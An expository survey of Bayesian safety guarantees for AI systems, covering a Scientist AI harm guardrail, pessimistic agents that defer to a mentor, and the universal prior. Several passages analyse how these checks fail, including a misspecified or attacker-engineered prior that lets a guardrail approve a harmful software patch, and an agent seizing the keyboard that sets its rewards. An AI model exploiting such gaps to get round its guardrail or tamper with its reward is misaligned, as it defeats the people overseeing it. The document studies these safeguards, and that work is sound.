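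An appendix uses geometry instead, treating a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. All the arrows in a band are equally long. If they point in random directions and 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter for a particular harm, those 100 dimensions account for 1% of an arrow's squared length on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they account for 10% or more is below $10^{-313}$. The team warns that such a large share may no longer be rare if the errors that matter lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

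The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training does not depend on the consequences of answers, so it has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. It could still favour them through an accidental correlation. The team suggests looking for one by testing whether gradients, or other quantities that steer training, can be used to distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar loss. Researchers could also train many predictors and search them for dangerous ones. Finding many with similar loss would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

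Neither argument does much to rule out a harm that a single wrong answer could cause. The paper covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, and LawZero lists one-off honest mistakes among the exclusions from its case.

### A hazard that the posterior misses

Even a Predictor that matches $P_n$ exactly is safe only if $P_n$ assigns enough probability to the relevant hazards. This condition, called guardrail adequacy and written $a_H(P_n) \leq A_{\text{safe}}$, is a separate assumption that designers must check or justify for each use.

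One reason for the condition is that small risks can add up. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the guardrail can release 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of $H$ by just under 0.01. If the effects add, they could raise the probability of $H$ from 1 in 1,000 to about 96%.

A misspecified prior causes a different problem. Lu and Bengio imagine an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor assesses the proposal first. Suppose the chance of a serious outage is 1% without the patch. With the patch, it is 1.2% under one theory and 60% under the true theory, in which the patch interferes with an old component. Both theories fit the data equally well, and a theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. The table shows what a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.2$ does if the Predictor matches $P_n$ exactly.

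| True theory | Its posterior | Outage probability under $P_n$ | Rise in log-odds | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As short as its rival | 50% | 30.6% | 3.78 | Blocked |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 1.26% | 0.23 | Blocked |
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% | 1.20% | 0.18 | Approved |
| Missing | 0 | 1.20% | 0.18 | Approved |

In the second row, a theory with a posterior of only 0.1% is enough to block the patch, which is an advantage of measuring harm against a low baseline. In the last two rows, the guardrail approves the patch even though the true rise in log-odds is 5.0.

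The formal condition doesn't detect this failure, because $a_H(P_n)$ is itself estimated using $P_n$. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.5, the last row passes with 0.18, even though it fails the requirement behind the formula, that the posterior should identify real hazards. A formula for that requirement would have to use $P^*$ in place of $P_n$, and nobody knows $P^*$.

The theorem still holds, and its bound improves. If the patch is the only decision, no predictor can raise the log-odds by more than 0.18 according to $P_n$. No predictor is then dangerous by the paper's definition, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ and the bound are both zero. As with the off-switch theorem, the guarantee holds according to the system's own estimates.

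The argument about coordinated errors doesn't help here either, because it concerns only departures from the posterior $P_n$. If $P_n$ lacks the theory that explains how the chatbot's replies harm people, all 10,000 wrong ratings follow from that one omission. The Predictor makes these errors by matching $P_n$ perfectly, so training pushes it towards them.

### Honest and wrong

Bengio's team accepts that an honest predictor can be mistaken. The team uses the posterior $P_n$ as the standard of honesty because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the hypotheses, and not on any goal that a misleading answer could serve.

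In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio went further and argued that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. The paper's related result is that a Predictor with enough training will rarely be confident when $P_n$ is not. This supports trusting the Predictor's confidence only if $P_n$ is reliable, and a misspecified posterior can be extremely confident, as the coin learner was.

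To connect $P_n$ with the real world, the paper does require a grain of truth. Every causal model has positive prior probability, and at least one must be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it yields $P^*$. The paper defends this by pointing out that natural language, mathematics and code can together express every known scientific model. It also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past event, so it assumes that no hazard will have an entirely new mechanism. The safety theorem uses neither requirement.

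The paper excludes from its scope the case where someone engineers the prior or the data so that the posterior leads to harm. In the patch example, an attacker could do this without deleting any theory, by choosing a description language in which the true theory takes 20 extra bits.

The penalty on length can also favour the wrong theory when there is no attacker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier description of Scientist AI, relies on the penalty to suppress theories that contain hidden agendas, since ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. The penalty lowers the prior of a true theory about a complicated hazard in the same way.

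Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection among several. In their architecture, ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and checks on the environment also assess important actions, and some decisions need human approval. A trial run of the patch on a copy of the system might reveal the outage even if the Predictor's prior lacked the theory that explains it. This resembles Carey's idea of a shutdown module that does not rely on the robot's prior.

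### Hypotheses in human language

The main reason for expecting the prior to contain the truth is the breadth of the hypothesis class. In the 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed representing hypotheses as computer programs of any length, with a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits. He expected this class to include the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could assemble from existing theories. The second possibility gives much weaker protection, because a guardrail that relies on the best human theory may miss a hazard that the theory omits.

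This prior favors published human theories, because a program can cite one instead of spelling it out. Picking one document out of ten million takes 24 bits, while stating a new theory might take thousands. Bengio hopes that an AI able to read the scientific literature would then miss only the theories that humans also miss.

Giving a theory a positive prior does not ensure that the neural network ever considers it. Bengio regards missing a plausible theory as the more serious danger, because the guardrail may then be confidently wrong about harm, whereas wrongly including an implausible theory may make it too cautious. Sampling from the network won't reveal the gap, because the network almost never generates the missing theory. Bengio suggests deliberately exploring hypotheses the network considers unlikely.

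*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this search to a visually impaired person's search for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Supplying the network with known human theories at least prevents it from missing those. The 2025 paper also leaves open which language should describe theories, and whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about that choice.

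Natural language also helps designers say what counts as harm. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues considered it impractical to label large numbers of examples by hand, and suggested that a system could learn to translate a written safety rule into formal variables and assign probabilities to the rule's possible readings. The 2026 paper adopts this idea and assumes that the Predictor does not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data rule it out.

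### Theories about part of the world

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues left bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem. Suppose a complete theory must cover 1,000 subjects, and the hypothesis class is right about 999 of them. No complete theory in the class is true, so the 2024 bounds don't apply, even to an action whose effects depend only on chemistry, which the class gets right. A bound for partial theories might only require the class to be right about the subjects relevant to the action.

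The existing proof does not carry over easily. It tracks how the true theory's posterior changes with each observation, so it requires every theory to assign a probability to everything the learner observes. A theory of chemistry, for example, assigns no probability to an election result. Something else has to supply the missing probabilities, and the theory's score then depends partly on that source.

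In the 2025 paper, the same neural network that answers questions also estimates how probable each theory makes the data, averaging over everything the theory leaves open. This allows approximate theories to compete within their own domains. Quantum physics can predict the behaviour of a few atoms but requires too much computation for large molecules, so the system would rely on chemistry there and on biology at still larger scales. However, the network tends to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if applying the theory takes a lot of computation, so a true theory can lose posterior probability.

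The 2026 paper adds a second network, the Explainer, which selects a few relevant statements for each question. For example, if the question involves somebody's claim, one of the statements must address whether the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and uses them to improve its answer. Theories from several sciences can also coexist within one causal model. These features make it practical to compute with partial explanations, but the paper still requires at least one complete causal model that yields $P^*$, and it does not derive a bound on the true probability of harm from partial explanations.

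Such a bound would also need a way to identify which subjects matter for an action. In the patch example, a theory could be entirely correct about the patch and still give a 1.2% chance of an outage because it leaves out the old component.

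## The pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

The guardrail and the Predictor assess actions that another system proposes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that chooses its own actions and plans for the worst case among the theories it finds plausible. They wanted it to avoid catastrophes its designers had not thought of, so they don't give it a definition of harm. It learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe.

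### Traps

Reinforcement learning agents normally learn what works by trying it. This is a bad way to learn about traps, which are states where an agent permanently loses the chance of high reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one world, action $a$ yields a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action $b$ even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second world is the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess which action to take first, and if it guesses wrong, it can't recover, whatever it learns afterwards.

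Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Neither assumption holds for tasks like surgery, where some mistakes can't be undone.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, it eventually acts as well as any agent could from its current position. Such an agent must keep exploring. If no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, because no other policy could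 do better from there.

An agent can avoid this gamble if it can learn from somebody who already knows what is dangerous.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Each of the pessimistic agent's hypotheses is a world-model, which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them in order until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts. Value is average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

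Suppose there are three world-models and two actions:

| | World A (90%) | World B (8%) | World C (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New action | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only world A and takes the new action. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers world B, where the new action is worthless, so it takes the familiar one. With $\beta = 0.99$, it considers all three worlds. Each action is now worth 0 in at least one of them, so the agent defers to the mentor, as it does whenever its best worst-case value is zero.

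The agent may also defer when the mentor seems likely to do better. It has a second prior over policies the mentor might be following, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it samples one world-model and one mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates what that policy would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and the agent samples world A and a mentor policy that would take the new action. The mentor's value is then 0.9, which is 0.4 above the agent's worst-case value of 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20%.

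Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. Both results hold with probability one, but neither includes a bound on how long this takes. The agent may also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

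### A false world that keeps the agent cautious

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as all those in which the agent has just deleted a shared folder. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

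The mentor might still cause $E$, so the theorem protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid it. The constant $c_E$ comes from the proof, which has five steps:

1. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world in which everything is the same until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever.
2. The class contains this copy. Cohen and Hutter use a class of all world-models that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. Running $\mu_E$ means running $\mu$ and checking at each step whether $E$ has happened. If that check is cheap enough, the copy stays within the limits. It therefore has a positive prior, and $c_E$ is that prior divided by $w(\mu)$.
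3. Until $E$ happens, the two worlds predict exactly the same data, so the posterior of $\mu_E$ is always $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
4. By the supermartingale argument behind the guardrail bounds, the posterior of $\mu$ probably never falls far below its prior. The posterior of $\mu_E$ doesn't either.
5. All the world-models outside the agent's set have a combined posterior below $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ has more than that, it must be in the set. Any policy that would cause $E$ at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a better policy or, if there is none, defers.

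The proof can fail only if the posterior probability of the truth falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or lower, which happens with probability at most the fraction in the theorem.

Steps 4 and 2 rely on separate assumptions. Step 4 requires the true world to be in the class and have a positive prior. Step 2 requires the class to be closed under the copying operation, so that for each world it contains, it also contains that world's zero-reward copy for every event the theorem is meant to cover. Cohen and Hutter point out that any class closed in this way would work.

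This agent needs more than a grain of truth to be safe. If the true world gives high reward for causing a catastrophe, an agent that knew the true world perfectly would cause it. The pessimistic agent refrains because it can't rule out $\mu_E$, which is false but fits all the data until someone causes $E$.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that another false hypothesis could discourage the agent from tampering with its rewards. Suppose an operator types the rewards on a keyboard. The agent will consider a world-model in which its reward is whatever someone types, and under that model, seizing the keyboard would increase its reward. It may also consider a world-model in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. If it does, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value.

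### One in ten million

Suppose the true world has a prior of 0.001 and the copy has a hundredth of that, so $w(\mu) = 0.001$ and $c_E = 0.01$. Their product is 0.00001. For a failure probability of at most 1%, the designer needs

$$1 - \beta = 0.01 \times 0.00001 = 0.0000001$$

The agent may therefore ignore only one ten-millionth of its posterior. Even with $\beta = 0.99$, the theorem's lower bound on the agent's probability of success would be −999, which guarantees nothing.

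With a single choice of $\beta$, this agent has at least a 99% probability of causing none of the events whose $c_E$ is 0.01 or more, because the guarantee for all of them depends on the posterior of the true world. But if the prior halves with each extra bit of description, only events that can be described in fewer than seven bits have a $c_E$ that high. An event that takes 30 bits has a $c_E$ of about one in a billion, and $1-\beta$ would have to be about one in a hundred trillion to cover it. To choose $\beta$, the designers therefore have to guess how long a description of the catastrophe would be, although they don't have to write one.

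Such a large set of world-models makes the agent depend heavily on its mentor. Its worst-case values are lower, so the mentor more often looks like the better choice, and the agent needs more evidence to rule out the worlds in which all its actions are worthless. The theorem also applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. For example, the agent's thousandth action is unprecedented until step 1,000, and if $\beta$ is high enough to cover that event, the agent will leave that step to the mentor. In a forum post about the design, Cohen (2020) expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it acts and to be less likely to outperform humans, and is unsure how useful it would be at a safe setting.

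Cohen and Hutter reply that the small prior is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could take the first $N$ actions. The resulting posterior would then become the new prior, as with the imitator discussed alongside the guardrail. If this raised $w(\mu)$ from 0.001 to 0.5, the required $1-\beta$ would rise from one in ten million to one in 20,000.

This only solves half the problem, because data can't raise $c_E$. The true world and its copy make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so the copy keeps a hundredth of the true world's weight however long the mentor is in charge. Even if the agent became almost certain of the true world, $1-\beta$ could not exceed about one in 10,000.

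### When the true world is missing

Cohen and Hutter consider realizability a harmless assumption if the class is broad enough to include every computable world. Without realizability, $w(\mu)$ is zero, the fraction in the safety bound is undefined, and no choice of $\beta$ helps.

Some protection may survive, since wrong world-models have zero-reward copies too. Suppose the leading model is wrong and has a posterior of 50%, and its copy has a hundredth of that, or 0.5%. With $1-\beta$ at one in ten million, 0.5% is easily enough to keep the copy in the set, so the agent avoids $E$ or defers, as before. The proof uses the truth only to ensure that some model always keeps enough weight for its copy to stay in the set. When the truth is absent, the proof doesn't guarantee this, though a wrong model may still keep enough weight.

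But the true world's absence may also break the closure assumption. Whether an action causes a catastrophe depends on how the true world works, so checking for the catastrophe may take nearly as much computation as simulating that world. For example, a software patch might cause an outage by interfering with an old component. It is easy to check whether the agent installs a patch, but checking whether the patch interferes with the component requires facts about the component. If those facts are too complicated for the class, it may not contain the zero-reward copy for the interference event either. The agent would still hesitate before installing its first patch, but once the mentor has safely installed a different one, the simpler event of installing a patch has a precedent and no longer deters the agent.

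The guarantee of matching the mentor fails more clearly. It relies on a lemma that the predictions of every model in the agent's set eventually match the true probabilities. Suppose the agent watches the coin from the background section, which lands heads 60% of the time, and considers only rates of 30% and 80%. At each step, it can bet, which pays 1 on heads and almost nothing on tails, or pass, which pays 0.7. The mentor always passes.

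At first the agent passes too, because betting is worth only 0.3 in the worst case it considers. After about 185 typical tosses, the posterior probability of the 30% hypothesis drops below one in ten million, and the agent stops considering it. It now expects 0.8 from betting, so it bets at every step and earns 0.6 on average, while the mentor would earn 0.7. It doesn't ask for help, since it believes passing would be a mistake.

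Here the agent stops asking although it shouldn't. In other cases, its probability of asking may never settle at zero. Suppose the mentor now always bets and the true rate is about 56.1%. The posterior keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, as it did for the coin learner. When they are about equally probable, the agent's best worst-case value is 0.7, from passing. Half the time it draws the 80% world, where the mentor would earn 0.8, and it then asks if the random margin is below 0.1. The margin is between 0 and 2, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of asking, which recurs every time the posterior swings back.

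### Whether the mentor still protects the agent

A mentor can prevent a mistake only if the agent asks first, and the agent uses its posterior to decide when to ask. The betting agent is wrong about needing help for the same reason it is wrong about the coin, so the mentor could not stop a bet that led to a trap. A misspecified agent is safer if its remaining models are too pessimistic, because it then keeps deferring, but it is also less useful.

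Experiments with non-Bayesian agents point to a similar difficulty. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh et al., 2024) studied agents in the video game CoinRun that had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Asking a mentor for help improved their performance. But agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes, which would be too late in a world with traps.

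Kosoy's agent uses a stricter rule than Cohen and Hutter's. Each of its hypotheses describes both the world and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Kosoy assumes the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, the agent's loss compared with the best policy goes to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

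This rule also requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The bound on the loss grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$ for $N$ hypotheses and shrinks only with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon. Doubling the number of hypotheses therefore requires a horizon about 64 times as long to keep the same bound, which limits how far a designer can guard against misspecification by making the list longer.

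### Assumptions about the mentor instead of the world

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a prior over worlds, and so without a grain of truth in one. In its place they make an assumption they call local generalization. Let $p(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $m(s)$ be what the mentor would do there. Then for any two situations $s$ and $s'$,

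$$\big|\,p(s, m(s)) - p(s, m(s'))\,\big| \;\leq\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds risk of at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them, and its small errors there add up.

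The agent therefore also needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. It learns from the mentor's answers which policies in the class predict the mentor well, and uses them to propose an action. It then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If none is similar enough, it asks again. Any mistake it makes without asking therefore happens in a situation similar to one where the same action was right, which limits the damage. As the time horizon grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

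A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's in worlds with traps and infinitely many states, and the result doesn't require a prior that includes the true world. The only remaining realizability assumption is that the mentor's policy, which need not be optimal, is in the known class.

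The guarantee may require many questions when situations have many relevant dimensions. For $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring other factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could reduce the number considerably.

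Their agent also needs a perfect measure of how far it is from familiar situations. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two far apart. If the measure placed them close together, the agent could apply the mentor's advice about the smaller spot to the larger one without asking.

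## The universal prior, which includes every computable world

Plaut and colleagues did not need a true world-model because they assumed more about the mentor. Another way to guard against a prior that excludes the truth is to choose one that leaves almost nothing out. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior, which covers every hypothesis a computer could run.

### Every program as a hypothesis

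Solomonoff's universal prior includes every hypothesis whose predictions a computer program can calculate. It gives each hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its predictions.

One can also picture the prior as a computer that runs any program it is given and receives fair coin flips as input. A particular 20-bit program then comes up with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The learner's probability for data $x$, written $M(x)$, is the probability that the computer's output starts with $x$. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that for every hypothesis $\rho$ in the class,

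$$M(x) \;\geq\; 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

This is the dominance relation from the background section, and here it holds for all computable hypotheses. If the true theory takes 300 bits, the learner's total log loss never exceeds the theory's by more than 300 × ln 2, or about 208. The coin learner that settled on 80% heads lost 0.105 more per toss than the truth, so it would have passed this limit after about 2,000 tosses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a similar result for data that follow a deterministic rule, where the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

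The universal prior also gives positive weight to exact values that have zero weight under a smooth prior, such as a coin's 60% chance of heads, because a short program can compute 0.6. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, only values that no program can compute get zero weight.

### Why realizability looks harmless here

Cohen and Hutter call realizability "innocuous" for this class. The class contains every theory whose predictions scientists know how to calculate, and every theory nobody has thought of yet, as long as a computer could run it. It also includes theories that involve chance, because the programs can output probabilities. Realizability fails only if the world behaves in a way that no program describes.

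Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that this is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that, as far as he knew, nature was not bound by the computational limits of statisticians.

However, the inequality above requires no assumption about nature. It holds for every possible sequence of data, including sequences that no program could generate. The learner's total log loss is at most $K$ bits more than that of any computable predictor with a $K$-bit program. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to show that induction succeeds whenever any method could. For someone who only wants good forecasts, this is a powerful argument for a broad prior. If the world is computable, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and if it isn't, no predictor that people could build will do much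 better over time.

Bengio relied on similar reasoning in his 2024 proposal to favour shorter programs, where he assumed that the correct hypothesis has a reasonable length.

### A true theory of 300 bits

A broad prior fixes several of the failures in earlier sections, at least in principle. A universal prior over formulas would have given Carey's faulty robot the small grain of truth it needed. The correct formula and the faulty one differ only in a sign, so their programs are probably about equally long and would start with similar weights.

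The universal prior also helps the pessimistic agent, whose safety proof requires the prior to include a world identical to the true one except that a catastrophe ends all reward. The class of all computable worlds contains such a world for any catastrophe that a program can recognise, however long the check takes.

If the true theory has a positive prior, the guardrail's bound holds for a small enough $\alpha$. But a theory of 300 bits, about the length of 37 characters of plain text, has a prior of around $5 \times 10^{-91}$. To keep the risk of losing the true theory to 5%, the designer would need an $\alpha$ below $2.5 \times 10^{-92}$. At the start, the guardrail would then have to check every theory of up to 304 bits.

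The designer also doesn't know that the theory has 300 bits, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Finding a program for a theory shows that $K$ is at most that program's length, but a designer who had a program for the true theory of the world would not need a broad prior.

Letting the guardrail learn first, as Cohen and colleagues suggested for their imitator, removes many wrong theories, but not those that are wrong only about things nobody has tried.

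Suppose theory A fits all the data and predicts that a certain untried action is harmless. The true theory is A plus a 50-bit clause that describes a real hazard of that action. The true theory's posterior stays at about $10^{-15}$ of A's, so $\alpha$ must be smaller than that for the guardrail to check it. But another 50-bit clause could describe an imaginary hazard, such as that opening a particular valve kills everyone in the building. A plus this clause has the same posterior as the true theory. A guardrail that checks for the real hazard therefore also blocks opening the harmless valve, along with any other untried action that a similarly short clause could describe as harmful.

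Bengio's proposal has the same problem. It rejects an action if, for some hypothesis, the probability that the hypothesis is true and the action causes harm is above a threshold. Even if the true theory assigns probability 1 to harm, this probability can't exceed the theory's posterior, so the threshold would also have to be below $10^{-15}$ to reject the action. A mentor would have to open the valve to show that opening it is safe.

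A prior this small is also a problem for the off-switch robot that expected human error in 1% of cases. It waited only if the harmful value had a probability above about 0.47%. Under the universal prior, any single hypothesis of eight bits or more starts below that level, so the robot acts unless other evidence has raised the probability of harm.

The limit on total prediction error also does not prevent disasters, because it counts errors without regard to how much harm they do. If the true hypothesis takes 300 bits to describe, the learner can stay within the limit while assigning a probability of $2^{-300}$ to a catastrophe that is certain to happen. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for the data has more than $m$ bits, the learner is not guaranteed to get any of its first $m$ predictions right.

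### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it is first given a translator, so switching languages changes $K$ by at most the length of that translator. This result, the invariance theorem, is the usual reason for treating the choice of language as unimportant. In the long run, the choice of language changes the total number of prediction errors only by a constant.

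The constant may be large, though. A 1,000-bit translator can change the relative weights of two hypotheses by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$ in either direction. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence of data, one can choose two versions of the universal prior whose probabilities for that sequence differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

Leike and Hutter show that for an agent that plans ahead, the effect may never wear off. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over worlds and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They pick any computable policy, which they call $\pi$, and construct a prior under which AIXI follows it:

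1. Let $\xi$ be the agent's ordinary universal mixture, the average prediction of all computable worlds.
2. Let $\nu$ be a world that behaves just as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever.
3. The new prior gives $\nu$ a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. It is still universal, because every computable world keeps a positive weight through $\xi$.

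With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that disobeying $\pi$ means zero reward forever. As long as it follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so this belief never changes. If rewards range from 0 to 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another action would have earned a reward of 1 at every step.

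Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent's task is to predict a sequence of bits, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. The agent earns a third of the possible reward, less than it would earn by flipping a coin. The true world is in its hypothesis class, so a grain of truth does not prevent this failure.

The dogmatic prior resembles the construction that made Cohen and Hutter's agent safe. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because of a false world in which that action ends all reward. The two differ in which actions end reward in the false worlds and in how much weight the prior gives those worlds. A designer could choose a policy $\pi$ that always defers to a human, but the safety would then come from the chosen weights, not from the breadth of the prior.

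Requiring a natural programming language may not exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators to and from some reference language, but a dogmatic language can meet that requirement. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, programs in the reference language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one, and the translator in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is simple. Someone would also have to choose the reference language. An earlier attempt to define natural languages by how easily they simulate one another failed because the equations had no solution.

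Making the agent explore more overcomes the dogmatic prior. An agent called BayesExp is built this way, and its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it ends up, whatever the language. But according to Leike and Hutter, it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Like the asymptotically optimal agents in the previous section, it may also end up in a trap.

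A system that only predicts is less vulnerable. Leike and Hutter observe that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then has no effect on its choices. The guardrail falls between a planner and a pure predictor, because it does not plan but must predict the effects of untried actions. The data may never correct a bad choice of language for those predictions.

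### Why no computer can use it

All this assumes that someone can compute the universal prior, which is impossible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Sterkenburg uses a short version of it to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. The first bit of the sequence is whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either one if they tie. Each later bit is chosen the same way, using the predictor's forecast given the bits so far. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step, so the sequence is computable.

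A classic rule for estimating frequencies gives a simple example. After $n$ bits with $k$ ones, it puts the probability that the next bit is a one at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose each new bit is whichever value the rule considers less likely, with ties producing a zero. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first bit is a zero. The probability of a one is then 1/3, so the second bit is a one. This returns the forecast to 1/2, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. A program of a few characters can print this sequence, but the rule keeps giving each bit a probability near 1/2. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same procedure applied to that predictor would generate a different sequence on which it fails.

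The universal prior can't be computable, because it learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin came close to a computable prior by including programs that may run forever without producing further output. Some of these programs never produce a next bit, so the probabilities of the next bit can add up to less than 1. But including them lets a computer approximate $M(x)$ from below, with an estimate that never goes down as it runs more programs for longer.

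To forecast the next bit, however, the learner divides the probability of the data plus that bit by the probability of the data. Its estimates of both can still rise by unknown amounts, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction. Sterkenburg explains that the estimated ratios converge to the correct forecast, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. AIXI's exact choices are even harder to approximate. Leike proves that no sequence of ever-improving calculations converges to them, although one can converge to choices that are nearly as good.

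Suppose the exact probability of harm is 60%. A guardrail that stops after a finite calculation may report 1%, because the programs that predict harm have not finished running. More computation would eventually correct the estimate, but there is no general way to tell when it has. This weakens Bengio's hope that safety would improve with computing power.

### What a finite version keeps

A practical system has to limit which programs it considers and how long it runs them. One contribution to the online discussion *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a version that considers only programs of at most $N$ bits and stops each after $T$ steps. This version keeps a form of the error limit. It makes at most about $K$ bits' worth of errors more than any predictor that has a $K$-bit program and fits within both cut-offs.

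| | Full universal prior | Programs within $N$ bits and $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth | For every computable world | Only for worlds within both cut-offs |
| Limit on extra log loss | Relative to any computable predictor | Relative to any predictor within both cut-offs |
| Guardrail bound, if $\alpha$ is small enough | Holds in every computable world | May fail if the true world is outside the cut-offs |
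| Pessimistic agent's zero-reward copy | Exists for every computable event | Exists only if the copy fits |
| Possible to compute | No | Yes, but very costly |

The true world is almost certainly outside the cut-offs, because it contains the computer on which the learner runs. Simulating the world exactly would mean simulating that computer, and the learner's calculation takes far more than $T$ steps because it runs every program in its class. Other equally powerful learners in the world would cause the same problem.

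Trying every program is infeasible even with a small cut-off on program length. There are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ programs of exactly 300 bits, so any real system would have to search for promising ones and might miss the one that predicts a hazard.

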